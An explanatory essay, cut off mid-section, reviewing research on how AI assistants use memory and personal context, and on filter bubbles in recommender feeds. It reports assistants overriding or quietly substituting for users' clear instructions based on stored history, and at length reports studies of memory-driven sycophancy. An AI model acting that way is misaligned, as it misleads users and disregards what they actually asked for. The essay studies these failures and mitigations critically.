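Assistants run a serious risk of wrongly overriding people's preferences, because most events don't change those preferences much. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked about their preferences before and after experiences they had planned. Of 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5% changed preferences substantially, meaning that two to five of six related ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that revised its notes after every event would usually be revising preferences that had not changed much. Someone who becomes a chief executive might start to prefer brisk answers, but many chief executives like long arguments. Unless the person's later remarks make the preference clear, the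 assistant would do better to ask.

Assistants don't always follow a clear instruction when it conflicts with what they remember about the user. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes assistants that used a user's history to contest or redirect the current request. People completed fewer tasks when the assistant resisted openly. When it substituted something else for what they had asked for, they still completed the task, but the result was less faithful to their instructions. Substitution is arguably worse, since a user who meets open resistance at least knows there is a disagreement. The paper recommends that assistants take history into account but let the user's present choice decide.

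### Choosing which notes to use

Most facts an assistant stores about a user are irrelevant to most requests, and models are poor at leaving them out. Zhang and colleagues showed three people and five models 3,969 pairings of a request with a fact about a user, and asked whether the fact should affect the answer. Each person marked the fact as relevant in about 20% of pairings, while the models did so in 40% to 60%. In a related test, the small model Qwen3-4B classed "the user is creative" as relevant to a simple factual question because the explanation could refer to creative processes.

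Suppose an assistant has 50 facts about a user, and people would consider 10 of them relevant to a request. At the rates measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most selective of the five models, the assistant would pick about 22 facts, of which 8 would be relevant and 14 would not. Those 14 could distort the answer even if they were all true.

Having one model check another's selection would not help much. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with one another at 0.60 but with people at only 0.30. People agreed with each other at 0.43, so relevance is partly a matter of opinion, but the models clearly share a way of judging it that differs from people's.

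Searching for notes that resemble the request did even worse. This is unsurprising, since a note about a nut allergy doesn't much resemble "Plan a birthday party for twelve", even though ignoring it could put somebody in hospital.

### Working the notes into an answer

In the last step, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only facts that people had already judged relevant. Annotators still rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as equal to or worse than generic ones. On average, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with the facts than without them, while the open models Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 did worse.

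When several open models judged the same answers, they gave higher marks to those that mentioned a fact about the user, for instance by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning", even if the rest of the answer was unchanged. Such mentions made almost no difference to people's ratings. The models that used them most when writing answers also tended to reward them most when judging. A developer who relies on such a judge could therefore train an assistant to display what it knows about users without making it more helpful.

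These annotators were rating answers meant for somebody else, and only the user knows whether an answer suits her. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) asked users themselves whether answers suited them. They built MyScholarQA, a research assistant that infers a profile from papers a researcher chooses, suggests ways to tailor a report to that profile, and writes the report. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the profiles, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the reports.

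In initial automated tests with synthetic users, judge models chose the system's personalised suggestions over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. But five real users in an early trial liked the two kinds of suggestion about equally, although all five preferred the personalised reports to generic ones.

Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used an improved version. The participants were satisfied with 73% of the profile entries, suggestions and tailored passages. The automated tests had missed the nine most common complaints about the rest.

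| Part of the system | What users disliked | Share of complaints about that part |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that didn't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Something true of a few papers, applied to the person in general | 17.9% |
| Profile | A convention of the whole field, presented as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
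| Suggestions | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| Suggestions | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
| Report | The wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignored part of what the user had approved | 22.8% |

The complaint about narrow suggestions shows that a system can identify a user's interests correctly and still offer her too little. A researcher who works on trivia questions may not want every report to be about them, and she may be using the tool to read about something else.

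Balepur and colleagues asked four language models to judge whether a user had been satisfied, giving them a definition of each complaint, six examples and the material the user had seen. None did significantly better than always answering yes, which would have been right two times in three. A model with more training on such judgements might do better. Some users, though, complained that a profile entry was accurate but unimportant, and it is hard to see how anyone else could know that.

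The participants were all computer scientists, and they rated their satisfaction in a single session. Several expected the tool to save them time, but the study didn't measure whether it did.

### What better models can and cannot fix

Better models and training should remove many of these errors. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on the annotators' judgements and used it to send doubtful notes back for revision. In a trial with 250 notes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. Training also made Qwen3-4B far more selective. In the example with 50 stored facts, it would now pick about 11, 7 of them relevant. However, it would miss 3 of the 10 relevant facts, while the untrained version would miss fewer than one.

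An assistant can't recover facts that are missing from its record of a person, however well it reads that record. If a woman asks whether to accept a job in another city, a better model can't deduce that her partner has just lost his job. It can recognise that information is missing, but having some facts about a person seems to make models worse at this. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) gave five models 30 requests for advice on behalf of each of ten invented people. Without memory, at most 1% of replies contained fabricated information. With facts about the person in memory, the advice was more useful, but 3.7% to 11.7% of replies contained fabrications, and every model mentioned fewer of the relevant facts it hadn't been given.

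Supplying more facts didn't solve this. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4 fabricated information in 3.3% to 5.3% of replies with memory, however much of the profile it received. Fabrication rates across the five models fell to between 1.7% and 4.0% when the same memory came with a list of areas of a person's life, such as health, money and family roles, with the gaps marked "unknown". The models also asked more questions. A language model did the scoring, so the exact rates are less certain than the direction of the change.

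Another difficulty is that some preferences depend on the situation. Someone who likes blunt criticism of her computer code may not want it for the eulogy she has written for her father, so the note "prefers blunt feedback" is true only on some occasions. *Cupid* (2025) criticises personalisation research for often assuming that preferences are fixed and apply to every task, and tests whether models can learn which preference belongs to which context. *PairPref* (2026) pairs a situation that calls for using a preference with one that calls for setting it aside. A model that uses the preference in both situations scores zero for telling them apart, as does a model that never uses it.

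Better models can learn more of these conditions from a longer history. But people keep meeting new situations, and the assistant often sees only what they type about them. The errors also accumulate when an assistant handles someone's messages and calendar for months. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) points out that an assistant will keep repeating the same mistake if it applies a preference outside its proper context or fails to update it.

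Sometimes a person has no settled preference for the assistant to find. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 68,000 prompts from 2023 to 2026, found that people increasingly ask assistants whether to quit a job or whether a relationship is right for them. Someone who asks such a question may still be making up her mind, and the reply may influence her decision.

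It can be hard to tell whether an assistant has found a user's preference or supplied one. One early user of MyScholarQA said of a profile, "It captures exactly what I have in mind but haven't expressed". The profile may have put an existing view into words, but people also agree with well-phrased descriptions of themselves that they would never have come up with. The user's approval would look the same in either case.

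## How personal context distorts an assistant's answers

Personal information can make an answer worse even when every stored fact about the user is true. In one test, an invented user who was a retired police officer asked what GDP measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained it correctly, then added that he might appreciate the idea because crime statistics measure a city's safety in a similar way. The remark did no harm, but he hadn't asked for it and it didn't help explain GDP.

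The example comes from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its tests, called PRISK, check for irrelevant use of personal details, omission of useful options, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the same questions with no information about the user, with a user profile, with retrieved memories of earlier conversations, and with both the profile and the memories.

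Each profile lists ten things about a person, such as age, job, income, health and emotional state. The memories relate to the question but don't help to answer it. For example, someone asks about the causes of the French Revolution, and the memory is that she enjoyed the food in Paris. The scores below are averages over the 13 models, and the best possible score is 100.

| What the score measures | No context | Memories only | Profile only | Both |
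|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100.0 | 95.4 | 50.9 | 54.0 |
| Including useful options | 81.3 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 39.6 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 86.9 | 67.3 | 30.9 | 25.3 |

Wang and colleagues summarise these results as average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These figures are the differences between the first and last columns in percentage points, not the share of answers that got worse or how much less useful users found them. For irrelevant details and sycophancy, a language model gave each answer a mark from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to a scale of 0 to 100. A loss of 45.9 points is therefore a little under two marks on the original scale.

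Six people checked 102 of the results and agreed with the model's judgements 84% to 90% of the time. But they saw the model's score and reasons before deciding, which probably made them more inclined to agree.

### Personal details where they don't belong

Without context, the score is automatically 100, because a model that knows nothing about a user can't bring up her job. The profile causes nearly all of the drop from that score. With both kinds of context, scores varied widely between models: 96.5 for GPT-5.4-mini, 86.0 for GPT-5.4, 21.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

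Most of these intrusions are more awkward than harmful. When a young man who had inherited some money asked what liquidity means in finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro began by offering condolences for his grandparent's death. Wang and colleagues also gave models standard questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and found that adding a profile reduced accuracy by at most 4.3%.

A true but irrelevant preference does more damage when it changes what the assistant recommends. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who asks for audio to help her sleep. The assistant has stored her preference for music with a strong rhythm, so it suggests fast tracks. Their benchmark, RPEval, pairs requests with preferences, and the task is to decide whether each preference should dominate the answer, support it or play no part.

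When the preference was irrelevant, people recognised this 86% of the time. The rate was 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, even though the prompt included an instruction to check whether the preference applied. In a harder version with three to eight irrelevant preferences, people rejected the whole set 75% of the time, while GPT-5's rate rounded to zero.

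Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, perhaps because they attend more closely to everything in the prompt. Their results only partly support this. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but the smallest of the four models did worst. In PRISK, larger models generally did better within the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, but GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Size alone is a poor predictor of which models have this problem, and a more powerful model may still have it.

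Memory software causes part of the distortion. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) put 1,700 questions to six models, with and without memory. Adding memory lowered a model's overall score for avoiding over-personalisation by 26.2% to 61.1% of its original value. The memory systems usually retrieved something even when a question was unrelated to anything the user had discussed before. The models then gave each piece of remembered text more than twice as much weight as each piece of the question, by a measure of attention.

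Simple search through old conversations did less harm than more elaborate systems that summarise the user's character and link events. But the elaborate systems recalled facts better, so a developer who compares memory systems only on recall may well choose one that intrudes more.

### Fewer options

To measure what personalised answers leave out, Wang and colleagues combined 100 requests for advice with 50 invented people. For each question, they pooled the options from all the answers into a set V. They then marked the subset A that would be useful to a particular person. If C is the set of options that the assistant offers that person, then

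coverage rate = |C| / |V|

useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|

Here the vertical bars count the options in a set, and C ∩ A contains the options that are both offered and useful.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant how to meet people in a new town. The assistant can draw on 20 suggestions, 12 of which would be useful to her. A generic answer lists 14, including 10 useful ones. When the assistant's context includes her age (58), her job as a nurse and her bad hip, it lists six, including five useful ones.

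| Answer | Options listed | Useful options listed | Coverage rate | Useful-item recall | Share of the list that is useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 14 | 10 | 70% | 83% | 71% |
| Personalised | 6 | 5 | 30% | 42% | 83% |

The personalised answer leaves out three useless suggestions, but also five good ones. Whether that makes it worse for her depends on how many suggestions she wanted and how good the remaining five are. Useful-item recall falls with each good suggestion omitted and doesn't account for the benefit of a shorter answer.

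The recall figures in the example are close to the averages in PRISK, where recall fell from 81.3% to 39.6% with both kinds of context. Recall fell for every model. For GPT-5.4-mini, which hardly ever mentioned irrelevant details, it fell from 86.5% to 39.1%. An assistant can therefore narrow its advice because of who someone is without showing it.

Which options the assistant omits is more worrying than how many. Wang and colleagues found that the chance of omitting a useful option varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, often along the lines of social stereotypes. The nurse may be grateful if the assistant leaves out the dance class because of her hip. But if it leaves out the coding club because she is 58, it has made a decision for her that she will probably never notice, which creates a filter bubble within a single answer rather than across a feed.

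The 42-point drop may be overstated, however. For one of the two questions that Wang and colleagues report in detail, all 13 pooled options counted as useful to each of the five people shown, so any short answer would score badly. Their separate statistical analysis of 200 question-person pairs put the effect on recall at about 5.5 percentage points for the profile and 2.5 for memories, which they call modest. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with a drop of 42 points. Personalisation probably does narrow advice, but the 42-point figure is not reliable.

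Memory can also make an assistant's answers to different questions more alike. If a user once mentioned hiking, for example, the assistant might bring it up in advice about her holiday, her birthday and her back pain. Hu and colleagues asked models varied questions about each of a user's interests and measured how much the answers differed. GPT-4o-mini scored 72 without memory and between 54 and 63 with it, where higher scores mean more variety.

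### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy produced the largest drop in PRISK, but the score also counts some adaptation that the user may want, because the judge marked how far each answer had moved from a general one towards the user's preferences. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side. Switching is fine when the question is which sofa to buy, but not when it is which side has the better evidence.

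A stricter test counts agreement as a failure only when the user has said something that calls for correction. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 such messages for invented users and gave them to 14 models. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, by amounts ranging from a negligible 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

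Another person's profile made little difference, so the effect depends on whether the information fits the user. The effect also shrank to 3.87 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message. The average of 7 points is a much better guide than PRISK's 62 to how often personal context makes a model endorse something it should have challenged.

#### What happened with real people's conversations

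Both of those studies gave models artificial histories. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) instead had 38 American students use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks in place of their usual assistants. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, whose users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in every case. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it never suggested that the person might have done something wrong.

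The models answered without context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from them. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
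| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

GPT-5.1 is an important exception because it did not become more agreeable when given a user's history. It still sided with the user in 41% of cases, so it wasn't particularly frank to begin with. The Llama result is less reliable because the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations, in which the model responded with gibberish.

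Filling the prompt with unrelated, machine-written conversations raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini, so some of the increase had nothing to do with the students. Long prompts don't always have this effect. Sycophancy fell slightly when Bhattacharjee and colleagues added their science and mathematics conversation.

The dilemmas weren't the students' own, and the answers were judged by a model that agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time. In a second test, the students themselves rated explanations of ten political topics by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Giving the models the students' conversations did not, on average, bring the explanations closer to the students' views. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to that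 student's views, on a four-point scale, than when it could infer nothing. A better understanding of the user, which would prevent many of the mistakes in the previous section, made this kind of mirroring worse.

#### Why a short note can be worse than a long conversation

In three of the five models, a short memory profile increased sycophancy more than the conversations it came from did. Jain and colleagues suspect that the accompanying instruction to personalise was partly responsible. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, that the software keeps only one side of a conversation when turning it into notes.

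Bensal and colleagues' benchmark, MIST, starts with questions that have an accepted answer. In an invented conversation, a user expresses a plausible misconception about the subject, and the model later has to answer the question. The researchers count how often a model that was right without any history switches to the user's wrong answer. They compare giving the model the whole conversation with giving it notes from one of three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep.

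| What GPT-5.2 received | Switched to the user's error, science and medicine | Switched to the user's error, moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The pattern held for all five models in the study. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The rates on science and medicine stayed low, so memory does far more harm when a model has no firm fact to rely on.

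Mem0 mostly stores what the user said, so its notes may record a user's mistake without the assistant's correction. Its rate on moral questions was therefore almost the same whether the assistant had originally supported the user's view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). With Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's side, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user had accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

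The way the software presents its notes also affects its answers. When Bensal and colleagues put the original conversations into the prompt that normally introduces memories, the switching rate on moral questions rose from 12.6% to 21.4%, even though the conversations were the same. Models apparently treat text labelled as memory as something to act on.

Stored notes can also help. When the user had been right and the model wrong, the notes led the model to the correct answer on 72% to 87% of the moral questions. But the model also follows the notes when the user was wrong. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary sycophancy, in which a model agrees with what someone has just said. A model with memory can defer to an old opinion that the user hasn't mentioned in the current conversation and may no longer hold.

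#### Where the tendency comes from

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. Developers train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and if people choose the flattering answer, the model learns to flatter. Participants in PRISM-X tended to like sycophantic answers, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in three large collections of such choices.

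In the collection with the strongest preference for agreeable answers, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In the collection with the weakest preference, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. One exception involved mistaken moral claims, where users of the website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while people in another collection, Community Alignment, slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

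Developers often train a model by having another model mark its answers against written criteria, which can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for 20 admirable qualities, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. After training on criteria that emphasised these qualities, the small model Llama 3.2 3B agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% after training on criteria that emphasised their opposites. The researchers deliberately chose qualities likely to cause trouble, so although the experiment shows that this can happen, it doesn't measure how often it does.

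### Training on one person's preferences

Training a model on one person's choices, instead of adding notes to its prompt, can damage abilities unrelated to that person's tastes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, studied the reward models that developers use to train assistants. These models score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers took a reward model that could already recognise safe and well-reasoned answers, and trained a separate version on each user's choices.

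On two of three datasets, the personalised versions became better at predicting their user's choices, but their scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. On the third, which contains people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, neither the predictions nor the test scores changed much. The five people in that dataset mostly agreed with one another, so there was little to personalise.

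This is weaker evidence about today's assistants than the 20% figure suggests. The experiments used models based on Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Both datasets that showed a loss contain artificial preferences, and in one the artificial users disagreed about almost everything. The tests also measured how well a reward model judges answers, not how safely an assistant behaves. A company could presumably limit the damage by combining a personal score with a general one, but this might weaken a benefit of personal training. In one dataset, a shared model failed to predict the choices of a user whose tastes differed from the majority's, while a model trained only on that user's choices predicted them well.

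### How much engineering can repair

The tests exaggerate the problem in some ways. PRISK's profiles are complete and placed right beside the question, whereas a real assistant usually has patchier information and may not use it for every request. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test with synthetic users, not an estimate of how often deployed assistants fail. Apart from the students' conversations, nearly all the histories in these studies are artificial, and language models did most of the marking.

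Several groups have also tried to repair the faults, with mixed results.

| Mitigation | What it recovered | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model first consider whether it needs the personal context (Wang and colleagues, five models) | Avoiding irrelevant details rose from 53 to 91, useful-item recall from 35 to 43, and resistance to sycophancy from 12 to 40 | None reported |
| Filter or condense memories before the model answers (Hu and colleagues) | Up to 20.0% on over-personalisation | Up to 8.5% on recalling and using facts about the user |
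| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken (Bensal and colleagues, Mem0) | Switching to the user's moral errors fell from 41.0% to 26.5% | Accuracy on a memory test fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
| Include the assistant's side when writing notes (same study) | The same rate fell to 20.3% | None; accuracy rose to 75.2% |
| Replace notes with a summary of the conversation (same study) | The same rate fell to 12.8% | None; accuracy rose to 75.7% |

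Developers seem able to fix most irrelevant remarks. GPT-5.4-mini rarely makes them, and having the other models reflect briefly removed most of theirs. Rearranging the stored notes also helps, but less. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that this reduced the leakage of details from one area of a person's life into answers about another by 8% on average.

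Feng and colleagues had some success with a method that uses the wording of a request to decide how a preference should affect the answer. For each way of using the preference, the model predicts how the user would have phrased the request if she wanted that, and compares this with what she wrote. For example, someone who wanted drumming to fall asleep to would probably have mentioned drums, so a request that doesn't mention them is probably not for drumming. The method reduced the severity of errors on RPEval by 26% and fixed about 80% of a set of failures from a commercial assistant, but slightly increased the number of answers that ignored a relevant preference. The commercial cases were all failures, so they can't show how often the method would spoil a good answer.

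The results on sycophancy also support the engineers' case. Bensal and colleagues argue that sycophancy isn't inherent to memory, since their summaries caused much less of it than Mem0's notes and preserved facts at least as well. They don't recommend summaries as a finished solution, because theirs had no way to reconcile new information with old, and contradictions would build up over months of use. Their method of including the assistant's side of the conversation was also crude, and often recorded the assistant's corrections as the user's own opinions.

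After reflection, the five models in PRISK still offered only 43% of the useful options, compared with about 81% without any personal context. This narrowing is the hardest of the effects to dismiss as a fault, because leaving things out is much of what people want from personalisation. The nurse with the bad hip may be glad that an answer omits the climbing wall but annoyed that it omits the dance class, and better software can't predict this from her age and medical history. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a more promising approach, in which users see several versions of an answer that draw on their stored memories in different ways, and the system learns from which ones they prefer.

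## Whether personalised feeds narrow what people see and believe

An assistant that leaves the dance class out of an answer narrows one decision, but a feed selects what a person sees many times a day for years. The activist Eli Pariser argued in his book *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that the effect adds up. He wrote that personalisation gives people "a unique universe of information" and ends up "indoctrinating us with our own ideas". His best-known evidence was an anecdote from 2011, when he asked friends to search Google for "Egypt". One friend's first page of results included links about the revolution there, and another's had none. The journalist Jacob Weisberg then asked five people with different politics to run identical searches, and found only minor differences between their results.

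Neither test was large enough to settle anything. Pariser's thesis also combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Personalisation reduces the variety of what a person is shown.
- It reduces that variety more than the person's own choices do.
- The narrower selection polarises opinion.

A personalised feed might show a woman fewer kinds of article than it did last year but still more than she would have picked for herself at a news-stand, and she might read them all without changing her mind. Evidence that a feed has become less varied therefore doesn't establish that it is narrower than what she would choose herself, or that it has changed her beliefs. Polarisation can mean that people's positions on an issue move apart, or that supporters of opposing parties come to dislike each other more, which political scientists call affective polarisation.

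### What counts as a filter bubble

Pariser warned of several dangers, including self-made propaganda, fewer chance discoveries and too much gossip. Bruns, in *Filter bubble* (2019), criticises him for never defining the term clearly, and researchers have since defined it in different ways. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, examined 40 studies and found that some looked for the bubble in what a recommender showed, some in what users clicked or watched, and some in what users came to prefer. Two studies can therefore disagree about filter bubbles and both be right, because they may have measured different things.

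*What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (Michiels, Leysen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a testable definition. A user is in a technological filter bubble if her recommendations become less varied over time because of choices by the parties involved in the recommendation. The loss can be "in any dimension of diversity", such as topics or political views. By this definition, a woman whose feed drifts from ten topics to three is in a filter bubble, even if she likes it better. A man who has only ever received football news isn't, because the variety of his recommendations hasn't decreased. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (Strecker, Bekavac and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bubble can protect people, for example from hate speech.

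The words "in any dimension" make the definition easy to satisfy. A feed that shows more political opponents but fewer news organisations would count as a filter bubble because of the second change alone. Anyone who reports a filter bubble therefore needs to say which dimension narrowed.

In an echo chamber, a related idea, people do most of the narrowing themselves by seeking out sources and people that share their views. Researchers call this habit selective exposure. It can happen without an algorithm, as when someone reads only one newspaper and has lunch only with people who read it too.

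### Narrow for one person, or the same for everyone

Recommenders can also reduce variety by showing everybody the same few things, which is nearly the opposite of Pariser's worry. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, separate the two possibilities by placing every item on a numerical scale of genres. For each user j, they calculate the mean μⱼ and the variance σⱼ² of the genres that the user consumed. Then

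diversity between users = variance of μⱼ across users

diversity within users = average of σⱼ² across users

filter-bubble effect = diversity between users / diversity within users

They also define homogeneity as 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the two squared diversities, so it is high when each person consumes a narrow range and everyone consumes much the same things.

Suppose the scale runs from −5 for far-left articles to 5 for far-right articles, and Ann and Ben each read two articles.

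| Situation | Ann reads | Ben reads | Diversity between users | Diversity within users | Filter-bubble effect | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reads one side | −5, −3 | 3, 5 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.06 |
| Both read the same centrist hits | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both read widely | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0.04 |

When both read the centrist hits, the filter-bubble effect disappears, but Ann's reading is just as narrow as when she read only the left. A recommender can therefore eliminate filter bubbles on this measure without broadening anyone's reading.

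In the simulation that Anwar and colleagues ran, this is roughly what happened. It followed 1,000 users through 100 rounds, and each user chose one item per round. The value of an item to a user was

U = q − |p − g|

where q is the item's quality, g is its genre and p is the genre the user likes best. Users had only rough impressions of quality and genre, which they combined with a signal from the recommender before choosing.

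Three recommenders that used data on past consumption all produced a weaker filter-bubble effect than having no recommender, because they drew everyone towards popular items near the middle of the scale. This widened the range for people with unusual tastes and narrowed it for people with mainstream tastes, so the average range within users hardly changed. One of the three only counted how often people had chosen each item and did not tailor its recommendations, which suggests that popularity caused much of the effect.

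The filter-bubble effect was stronger when users knew every item's genre exactly, because they could then stick to what they liked. A recommender that highlighted the most popular items within each genre, and was also not personalised, had the opposite effect, widening each user's range and making users more alike. These results depend on simple simulated users, but they are a good reason not to treat "less of a bubble" and "more variety for each person" as the same finding.

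### What happened when Netflix improved its recommendations

Economists have long argued about whether recommenders concentrate audiences on hits or spread them over obscure titles, and some predicted that both would gain at the expense of the middle. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested this with 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers in an experiment reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. For 60 days between February and April 2025, one group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released. These were routine changes, such as giving different weights to plays and thumbs-up ratings, and none aimed to promote moderately popular titles.

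The researchers ranked titles by how often people played them. With the improved recommender, recommendations and viewing shifted from the top 5% of titles towards the next 45%, while the bottom half's share hardly changed. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures concentration by squaring each title's share of the total and adding up the results, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays.

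Their explanation is that a recommender falls back on hits when it has too little data about a person. Suppose that of 100 subscribers, 60 would most enjoy a hit, 30 a moderately popular drama and 10 an obscure documentary, and that each gets one recommendation. If the recommender identifies half of the drama's fans and one of the documentary's, it recommends the drama to 15 people, the documentary to 1 and the hit to the other 84. If it improves and identifies 21 of the drama's fans, the hit drops to 78 recommendations and the index falls by about 10%. The documentary still gets only 1, because too few people have watched it for the recommender to predict who else might like it.

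Better personalisation therefore made Netflix's audience as a whole less uniform, which is good evidence against the fear that it makes everyone watch the same things. It is much weaker evidence about Pariser's fear that each person sees a narrower range. In the example, every subscriber gets exactly one recommendation before and after the improvement, so the index can fall without any change in the variety each person sees. The nearest measure of that variety is the number of different titles each subscriber played, which rose by 1.2%. This is some evidence against narrowing, but a subscriber could play more titles that were all of one kind, such as Scandinavian crime dramas.

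Both groups also had personalised recommendations, so the experiment can't show how personalisation compares with a list that is the same for everyone. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix at the time, cite an earlier experiment on Spotify that did have an unpersonalised comparison. It found that personalisation could increase engagement and spread total consumption over more products. But total consumption can spread out while each listener's range shrinks. This would happen if a hundred people who all played the same mixed playlist each switched to a different single genre.

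### Politics and news on X

Whether X's feed narrows what people see depends heavily on which kind of variety is measured. As part of a 2023 experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts that each of several hundred American users would see in the algorithmic feed and in the chronological one, which lists posts from accounts they follow. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Democrats therefore saw slightly more from the other side in the algorithmic feed, which fits what Milli and colleagues found on X a few months earlier.

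The mix of account types changed much more than the political mix. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while entertainment accounts' share rose from 42.4% to 51.6% and political activists' from 21.5% to 27.3%. The index from the Netflix study, applied to these averages, rises from about 0.30 to 0.36 across the five account types. So the algorithm brought Democrats a little more disagreement, but it concentrated the average user's feed on fewer kinds of source.

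Losing more than half of the posts from news organisations is arguably a bigger change than seeing a few more posts from opponents. But because the baseline is chronological, we again can't tell whether personalisation caused the loss. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so a single engagement ranking for everyone might also have pushed out the news.

### Whether algorithms narrow more than people do

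An early study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) found that the news feed's filtering reduced people's exposure to views that conflicted with their own, according to Anwar and colleagues. Facebook has changed its ranking many times since, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. Later work suggests that like-minded sources supply a significant share of what people see on Facebook, and that personalisation accounts for some but not most of this, according to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

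In the YouTube research that Liu and colleagues review, people's own choices also play a large part in what they see. People who watch extreme channels tend to subscribe to them, and people often reach political videos through links on other sites. Tests with automated accounts have produced less consistent results. In one, YouTube's recommendations led right-wing accounts to extreme videos. In another, accounts copied the histories of real users and then switched to moderate videos, and the recommendations soon stopped reflecting the extreme videos they had watched before. If recommendations adjust this quickly, people can leave a filter bubble by watching something else.

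Liu and colleagues also measured choices directly. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After a starting video, participants picked what to watch next from four suggestions, and could watch up to five videos. In the balanced version, two suggestions supported the previous video's side and two opposed it. In the slanted version, three supported it and one opposed it.

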